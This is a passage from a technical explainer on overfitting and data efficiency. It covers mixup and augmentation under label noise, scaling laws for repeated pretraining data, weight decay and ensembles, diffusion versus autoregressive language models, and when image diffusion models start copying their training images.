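For other models, the formula is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the slope of g changes noticeably. An example is g(x) = sin(10x) at x = 0 with label 0. For noise of standard deviation 0.01, the formula gives an added error of 0.01, and the true value is 0.0099. For a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives 1, but the true value is 0.43.

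Adding noise to inputs also prevents a model from fitting a wrong label with a narrow spike that leaves its other predictions unharmed. If the noise is wider than the spike, most noisy copies of the example fall outside it. The model must then either leave the wrong label unfitted or fit it over a region about as wide as the noise, which harms nearby predictions more.

Most of the noise added to a high-dimensional input pushes it towards inputs that never occur. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and if realistic images vary in only 30 directions around it, just 1 per cent of the squared noise lies along those directions. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore keep the noise on the surface where the data lie, which penalises the network's slope only along that surface. On strongly curved test surfaces, such as a rolled-up sheet, this predicted better than noise in all directions. These surfaces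 all sat in three dimensions and had known shapes, whereas nobody has a formula for the surface of realistic photographs, though crops and flips produce realistic images without one.

### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend pairs of training examples, labels included:

new input = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ
new label = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label is a list with 1 for its class and 0 for the others. The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when α = 1 and concentrates around one half as α grows. If a cat photograph is blended with a ship photograph at λ = 0.7, a pixel with value 200 in the cat image and 100 in the ship image becomes 170, and the target becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 ship.

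Suppose mixup blends a photograph of a cat, weighted 0.7, with one of a ship, weighted 0.3. If an annotator had labelled the cat "dog", the target would be 0.7 dog and 0.3 ship. Blending weakens the wrong label but doesn't remove it. With 20 per cent of labels wrong, 36 per cent of blends contain at least one wrong label, and wrong labels still supply 20 per cent of the total target weight. Mixup helps because the mislabelled photograph appears with a new partner and a new target each time, so the network has no fixed pair of input and label to memorise.

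Zhang and colleagues tested this by training an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with half the training labels randomised. They tried several strengths of each method, and the table shows error rates in per cent for one strength of each.

| Method | Lowest test error | Final test error | Training error on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.8 | 44.6 | 0.6 |
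| Dropout | 14.1 | 15.5 | 87.0 |
| Mixup, α = 32 | 11.3 | 12.7 | 85.7 |
| Mixup, α = 8, and dropout | 10.9 | 10.9 | 87.9 |

A network that always gave the true class would disagree with about 90 per cent of uniformly random labels, so the networks in the last three rows had memorised very few of the random labels. With α = 32, λ nearly always lies between 0.35 and 0.65, which is much stronger blending than suits clean data. On ImageNet, values of α from 0.1 to 0.4 worked best and large ones led to underfitting. At α = 0.2, blending reduced the error of a 50-layer network trained for 200 epochs from 23.6 to 22.1 per cent.

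Mixup can also create wrong labels. On a seven-segment display, an equal blend of a 2 and a 5 lights all seven segments and looks like a dim 8, yet the target is half 2 and half 5. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) shows that mixup produces some noisy labels unless the true class probabilities change linearly between examples. A network can learn the clean pattern first and fit these wrong labels later, as it does with ordinary label noise, so a long training run with mixup may still need early stopping.

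### When the labels are already wrong

Crops and flips of a mislabelled photograph all carry the same wrong label, so augmentation does not average out labelling errors. If nine people independently choose between two labels and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. A vote among nine crops of a photograph that one of them labelled is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, because every crop repeats the same decision. In the regression example, the mirrored copies halved the excess error by removing a weight. The excess error would have halved again, to 1/(2n), if each copy had come with its own independent measurement.

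Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, start from the correct premise that repeated transformations add no independent examples. They derive an error bound with an extra term for how far a transformation moves the input, and conclude that augmentation reduces the amount of label noise that training can tolerate. This conclusion doesn't follow, because they compare upper bounds on the error, and a looser bound doesn't mean that the network performs worse. Their bound also doesn't account for the variance that augmentation removes.

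Most experiments suggest the opposite. Pereira, Carneiro and Cordeiro (2022), in *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with different proportions of wrong labels. These are test accuracies in per cent with 50 per cent label noise. AutoAugment is a set of transformations selected by an automated search.

| Augmentation | Best epoch | Last epoch |
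|---|---|---|
| None | 62.96 | 39.67 |
| Mixup | 65.10 | 42.66 |
| Random crop | 76.04 | 54.94 |
| Crop, translation and shear | 75.38 | 70.46 |
| Crop, AutoAugment and mixup | 80.35 | 75.34 |
| All 13 basic transformations | 51.08 | 47.42 |

Cropping raised the best accuracy by 13 points, but accuracy then fell 21 points by the end of training as the network fitted the wrong labels. Adding translation and shear left the best accuracy about the same and reduced the later drop to 5 points. Using all 13 transformations together gave a lower best accuracy than no augmentation. Mixup alone helped far less than it did for Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because Pereira and colleagues used its default strength. The best accuracies are optimistic, because the researchers used the test images to pick the best epochs.

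The gain was small on Clothing1M, a collection of a million shopping photographs with real labelling mistakes. Combining crops, AutoAugment and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, raised accuracy from 70.30 to 71.85 per cent. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so augmentation had less to add, and shops' labelling mistakes tend to follow patterns that remain however the image is cropped.

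It also matters whether images get new random transformations each time they are used. *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Nishi, Ding and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with a fixed dataset of twice the original size. With 90 per cent label noise on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was 31 to 35 per cent for the fixed dataset and 70 to 76 per cent for new transformations. In the calculation with the cats, two fixed versions per photograph also slow memorisation much less than many versions do. However, all these runs used DivideMix, a method that replaces the labels of examples with unusually high loss with the networks' own predictions, so the figures don't show the effect of augmentation alone.

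Strong augmentation can interfere with methods that use high loss to detect wrong labels, because when every example is hard to fit, correctly labelled examples have a high loss too. Nishi and colleagues reached 91.88 per cent accuracy by judging the labels on lightly transformed images and training on heavily transformed ones.

### Comparison with weight decay and dropout

In the ImageNet experiments described earlier, augmentation helped more than the other regularisers. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, systematically compared these methods using three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table gives the average improvement in test accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy without any of these methods. Light augmentation means flips and shifts of up to a tenth of the image, and heavier augmentation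 adds rotations, scaling and changes of contrast and brightness.

| Augmentation | No weight decay or dropout | Weight decay and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.02 |
| Light | 8.46 | 7.88 |
| Heavier | 8.68 | 7.92 |

Augmentation alone did slightly better than augmentation combined with weight decay and dropout. The advantage grew when data were scarce. With a tenth of the training images, networks with only light augmentation kept 68 per cent of their full-data accuracy on average, against 61 per cent for those that used all three methods.

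Hernández-García and König kept the weight decay and dropout strengths the original designers had tuned for the full datasets, even when they trained on less data. In ridge regression, the best penalty is ten times as strong with a tenth of the data, so those settings are likely to be wrong for smaller datasets. The results show that augmentation needs less retuning, which is useful in practice, but they do not show that well-tuned weight decay and dropout are redundant. Weight decay also controls the effective learning rate in networks with normalisation layers, and augmentation does not replace that effect.

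### When the label does not survive

Mirroring a picture of a cat preserves its label, but a mirrored 3 is no longer a digit. On MNIST with 20 per cent label noise, random mirroring was the only single basic transformation in Pereira and colleagues' experiments that lowered the best accuracy, from 98.31 to 97.62 per cent. Cropping can remove the object from the picture. *IPF-RDA* (2025) describes how such transformations destroy the information that determines the class and leave mislabelled or ambiguous images. Text is even more fragile. Deleting one word at random can turn "not worth seeing" into "worth seeing" while the label stays "negative", and a paraphrase can lose a negation or a number just as easily. Rewriting scarce text for language models, which the next section covers, carries the same risk.

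A transformation that is safe for one class can harm another. Changing the colours of a photograph hardly matters for recognising a bicycle, but it may remove the main difference between a lemon and a lime. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) cites ImageNet experiments by Balestriero and colleagues in 2022, in which random crops and colour changes helped some classes at the expense of others. Average accuracy can hide these losses. If nine classes gain 2 points each and a tenth loses 8, the average still rises by 1 point. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) instead measures the gap between the best and worst class with and without augmentation, and proposes a training method that widens it less. Checking the accuracy of each class takes little effort and is worth doing whenever a strong transformation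 is added.

### Images from a generator

A generative model can produce new training images instead of altering old ones. Many studies use generators trained on huge external datasets, so they add outside knowledge as well as extra examples. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, removed that advantage by training each generator only on the classifier's training set. They combined four kinds of generator with four classifiers on six image datasets, and added up to eight generated images for every real one.

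On CIFAR-100, three generators with fairly realistic output clearly helped the three weaker classifiers, but ResNet-18, the most accurate, did not improve or became slightly less accurate. On MNIST, the classifiers had little room to improve. The fourth generator, a variational autoencoder that produces blurry images, helped less on both CIFAR datasets.

Kua and Song explain this with a bound in which the distance between real and generated images offsets the benefit of a larger training set. They use the classifiers' error rates to estimate a minimum for that distance. If a classifier gets 20 per cent of real test images wrong but only 12 per cent of generated ones, the distance must be at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Generators with a larger minimum distance tended to help less on five of the six datasets. The bound is too loose to predict the size of any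 gain.

Adding generated images also lengthens training, because the number of epochs stays fixed and each epoch has more steps. Kua and Song therefore ran separate tests that added equal numbers of cropped, flipped and otherwise transformed real images. These runs achieved most of the largest gains without a generator. The datasets had no added label noise, but a generator that learns each class from its labelled examples would presumably learn the wrong labels along with the right ones.

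## Language and diffusion models trained on repeated data

Image classifiers usually see the same photographs dozens or hundreds of times, so augmentation has many repeats to vary. Most large language models have seen most of their text only once, and they hardly overfit. This is starting to change because good text is becoming scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computing power spent on training grows fourfold.

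### Why a single pass hardly overfits

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Let w be the weights after some number of steps, and suppose the next batch contains only new text. The loss on that batch comes from w, which depends only on earlier batches. Averaged over possible batches,

loss on the next batch = test error of the model with weights w

In the first epoch, each batch is new to the model, so it works as a test set until the model trains on it. The gradient of the batch loss also equals the gradient of the test error on average, so gradient descent lowers the test error directly. Neither is true in the second epoch, because the weights already depend on the batch, including its noise. The loss on the batch is then too low to be a fair estimate of the test error, and its gradient leads towards a better fit to the training text.

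A model can still predict poorly after one pass if it is too small or has seen too little text. The Chinchilla law, a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to many training runs in 2022, has a term for each:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E corresponds to the Bayes error, the loss that remains because the next word is partly unpredictable. The law has no term for overfitting because it assumes every token is new.

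Real text collections contain duplicates, so a model sees some passages more than once even in a single pass. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) measures the harm in a controlled test with a model of 344 million weights, where repeated documents took up 10 per cent of the computation. At the most harmful number of repeats, the model did only as well as one trained without repetition using 67 per cent of the computation.

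### How many epochs are nearly as good as new text

The standard reference on repeating a whole collection is from 2023. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion weights. An 8.7-billion-weight model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. They summarised their runs by counting the new tokens that R epochs on U tokens are worth:

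U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15))]

Training for four epochs on a text dataset of size U is equivalent to training once on about 3.7U of new text, close to the full 4U. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to 10.5U, and no number of epochs is equivalent to more than 16U.

Under this formula, extra epochs never increase the loss. But Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some runs, for example at 44 epochs, and noted that the formula underestimates the loss there. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 analysis left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

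Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as new ones in the Chinchilla law and add a separate penalty for overfitting. Its simplest version is

P × (R − 1) × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of weights per distinct token. In a fuller version with four constants, it eventually outgrows the benefit of another epoch, and a larger model trained for fewer epochs does better. The 2023 paper had advised the opposite, a smaller model for more epochs.

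Lovelace and colleagues tested the laws by training the model that each one predicts will do best with the same text and amount of computation. The table shows their results for 500 million tokens at the larger of two computing budgets. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 18 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

| Law | Weights | Epochs | Perplexity |
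|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The models used to fit the law had at most 1 billion weights, so the recommendation of 2.2 billion was an extrapolation, but it held up.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) show that larger models tolerate fewer epochs only if the amount of text stays the same, which explains why studies disagree on the question. When they trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million weights, but after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave each model 2.5 distinct tokens per weight, the best number of epochs stayed near 4 at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion weights.

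Their measurements, like the penalty above, depend on z = (R − 1)N/U. Compared with the same number of new tokens, repetition raises the loss by about

0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte of text

A model with 100 million weights trained for four epochs on 500 million tokens has z = 0.6 and loses about 0.012 bits. These conditions are close to those in which Muennighoff and colleagues found four epochs nearly harmless. A model with 400 million weights trained on the same text and schedule has z = 2.4 and loses 0.052 bits, more than four times as much.

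The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. With 2.5 distinct tokens per weight, twelve epochs gave a lower loss than one epoch on general web pages but a much higher loss on computer code. Code is more predictable than prose, and in Chai and Xiong's tests more predictable sources tolerated less repetition. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematical text can largely replace new mathematical text, but heavily repeated Wikipedia text cannot replace new articles. A rule such as "four epochs are safe" is therefore only a rough guide.

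### Strong weight decay and ensembles

Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, and how much repeated data harms a model depends heavily on both. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. With ordinary weight decay, the validation loss rose if the model trained for too many epochs or had too many weights. For example, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million weights and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, which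 is broadly consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' work on optimal penalties.

Ensembles helped further. Each ensemble averages the logits of models trained separately on the same text, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. The table gives Kim and colleagues' estimates of the lowest loss each method can reach. All but the first are extrapolations to unlimited numbers of weights or models.

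| Method | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary weight decay, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, ever larger single models | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million weights | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 |

The ordinary method would need an estimated five times as much text, or about that, to reach 3.17. Without extrapolation, the best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion weights each, did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text.

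The gain from ensembles is consistent with the bias-variance decomposition. Averaging K independent predictions divides the variance from initial weights and batch order by K, and the gap between the ensemble's loss and its limit at large K fell roughly as 1/K. In large ensembles, the best members also trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model. Each member can overfit somewhat more because averaging removes much of the resulting variance, though not the errors that all members share from training on the same text.

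Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues sampled text from such an ensemble and trained a new model of 300 million weights on a mixture of the sampled and the real text. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained only on the real text.

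Another option is to reduce the number of active weights. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) finds that, with a fixed amount of text, the loss is lowest when about half the weights are zero, and that these sparse models keep improving for more epochs than dense ones.

### Language models that fill in hidden words

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model is instead trained on text with a random share of its tokens hidden, and predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Different tokens are hidden each time, so a repeated text gives the model a new prediction problem in each epoch, much as random cropping varies a repeated photograph.

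In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion language models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens. With 100 million, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They suspected that the diffusion models gained from learning to predict tokens in many orders. When they trained autoregressive models on 16 orderings of each text, the loss came close to that of the diffusion models. Hiding some input tokens or dropping attention weights did not help in their tests.

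In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 1 billion weights for 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens. It answered 56 per cent of questions correctly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 41 per cent for an autoregressive model. Hiding 10 per cent of the input tokens or using dropout improved the autoregressive model, but it still performed worse than the diffusion model. Diffusion models needed over 100 times as much computation to reach their best performance, and they eventually overfitted too.

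Both comparisons put the autoregressive models at a disadvantage. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, and Ni and colleagues took most of their settings from ordinary large-scale training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with strong weight decay, using 100 million tokens and models with 257 million weights.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
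|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay removed the diffusion model's advantage. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the small difference in the second row does not show that diffusion is worse. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly attributes the efficiency of diffusion models to the random masking of tokens, and finds that autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay can match or beat them. On present evidence, a developer with limited training text should tune the weight decay before switching to a different kind of model.

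Random changes to the input can still lower validation loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million weights on 75 million tokens. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose. Replacing 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the original tokens, lowered the minimum to 3.841. Combining random replacement with training on reversed text and on predicting tokens further ahead lowered it to 3.805.

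Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, so part of this gain might disappear with a stronger one. Xu and colleagues tested a related method on top of strong weight decay, adding a second loss on a copy of the text with some tokens hidden. This lowered the loss by about 0.006 for their smallest model and 0.03 for their two largest. They estimate that the effect is similar to training on about 1.3 times as much text, which is useful but much less than weight decay achieved.

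### Rewritten text

Another way to vary repeated text is to have a language model rewrite it. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) summarises experiments with over a thousand models trained on mixtures of web text and rephrased text. The best mixtures contained about 30 per cent rephrased text, and rephrased text alone did worse than web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) likewise finds that original web text is still needed for common-sense reasoning and variety of language. It also finds that turning documents into teaching material works better than plain paraphrase.

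*BeyondWeb* (2025) compares rewriting with repetition. With a training budget of 20 billion tokens, its baseline trains twice on the same 10 billion tokens, and other runs fill the second half of the budget with synthetic text. Only carefully designed rewriting did better than natural text. Rewriting can also make useful training data from documents that developers would normally discard. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), training on a mixture of filtered raw text and rewritten text matched or beat training on twice as many high-quality web documents.

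The rewriting model has usually been trained on far more text than the model in training, so it may add outside knowledge as well as variety, as image generators trained on external data do. The text that Kim and colleagues sampled from their own models adds no outside knowledge, because those models were trained on only the same 200 million tokens. Even text sampled from a single model of 300 million weights helped a new model of the same size, which reached about 3.43.

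### Fine-tuning on a small collection

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised collection, often for several epochs. The loss on each batch measures performance on unseen text only during the first epoch, and only if the text was not in the earlier training data. A model with 3 billion weights fine-tuned on 2 million tokens has 1,500 weights per token, far above the range used to fit the penalty formulas above.

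In a related measurement on a much larger collection, Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged its scores on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, several epochs | 35.8 |
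| The same, ensemble of eight | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

Repetition added 1.3 points, and the ensemble added almost 5 more. Strong weight decay did not help here, unlike in training from scratch. The ensemble also beat the model trained on 73 billion tokens, but that model was at a disadvantage because it was not trained with the smaller batches.

### Why an image generator could end up copying

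Image-generating diffusion models learn to remove noise. In each training step, the software adds random noise to a training image, and the network estimates that noise from the noisy image. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove the noise a little at a time.

Suppose that the noise has standard deviation s and that the network minimises the training loss perfectly. Estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the original image, and under squared loss the best estimate from a noisy image x is an average of the training images, in which image xᵢ has a weight proportional to

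e^(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2s²))

If each image is a single pixel, the training set might contain only the values −1 and 1. For a noisy value of 0.3 and noise with standard deviation s = 1, the best estimate of the original is about 0.29, a weighted average of the two. At s = 0.3, the nearer value gets more than 99.8 per cent of the weight and the estimate is about 0.997. As the noise shrinks to zero, the estimate becomes the nearest training value, so the generator always ends at −1 or 1, even if values in the real source are spread evenly between them. With photographs, it would also produce only training images, unless the number of training images grew exponentially with the number of pixels.

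This overfitting happens without any wrong labels. The added noise is new in every step, so the network can't memorise it. A perfect fit fails to generalise because the sample of images is finite.

### Two training times

Image generators mostly produce new images, although well-known ones, including Stable Diffusion, can reproduce some of their training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the length of training is the main reason most of the output is new. They trained networks on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted one as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

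In a network with 4 million weights, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. The network began to produce copies of training images only after about 300n steps. By these figures, copying would begin just as quality stopped improving if there were about 330 training images, but only after roughly 3 million steps if there were 10,000. Wider networks reached both points sooner, in proportion to their width.

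Copying starts later with more training images, even when networks have seen each image equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using all n images in every step, so that after a given number of steps each network had seen every image the same number of times. They needed this test because, with the usual batch of 512 images, 300n steps amount to about 150,000 epochs for any n, so copying could have depended only on how many times a network had seen each image.

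The earlier example of the cat photographs suggests why. If the loss is averaged over n examples, the eigenvalue of the pattern they share hardly depends on n, but the eigenvalues of the directions specific to each example shrink in proportion to 1/n. The time needed to learn the shared pattern therefore stays about the same as n grows, while the time needed to fit individual examples grows in proportion to n. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same two time scales in a solvable model with random, untrained features and Gaussian data.

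A developer can therefore stop training at any point in a wide interval before the model starts copying its training images, and a larger training set widens that interval. Image quality is a poor guide to when copying will begin, because it stayed the same for a long time beforehand. The loss on held-out images is a better guide, because it started to rise before copies appeared. If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, copying never starts, because the network can't represent a function that fits the training images perfectly.

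The main experiments used plain gradient descent with momentum, but developers usually train such models with Adam. On synthetic data, Adam produced the same two time scales in far fewer steps. The networks were also small, with 1 to 16 million weights. Bonnaire and colleagues cite other explanations for why the models do not copy training data, such as the structure of convolutional networks and a learning rate too large for the weights to settle into the perfect fit. These could act alongside the time scales. Ni and colleagues later found a similar pattern in text, where diffusion language models began to overfit later with more distinct tokens and earlier with more weights.

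### Copying is not the same as predicting badly

A model can memorise a training example word for word without overfitting. Suppose a language model gives each of the 50 tokens in a passage a probability of 0.99. Given the words just before the passage, it reproduces all 50 tokens about 60 per cent of the time. If those preceding words never occur in other texts, memorising the passage has almost no effect on the test error, which can keep falling. According to Feldman's argument about rare examples, some memorisation may even lower the test error.

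The reverse also happens. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, the test loss was already rising while the networks still produced no copies.

A small generalisation gap does not rule out harm from repeated data either. Chai and Xiong trained models on each portion of the collection many times in a row before moving on, instead of going through the whole collection once per epoch. This nearly closed the gap but raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

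As with image classifiers, test loss can rise without the model giving more wrong answers. Ni and colleagues trained an autoregressive model with 1 billion weights for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens and tracked the probabilities it assigned to right and wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. After the validation loss began to rise, the probabilities of both fell, but those of the wrong answers fell faster, so accuracy kept improving.

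Stopping training at the lowest validation loss may not prevent memorisation. A model learns a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data much as it learns a pattern shared by many documents, so it can memorise the passage early, while its predictions on other text are still improving. Developers who worry about privacy or copyright therefore have to look for copies directly, for instance by prompting the model with the beginning of a training document and comparing its continuation with the original.
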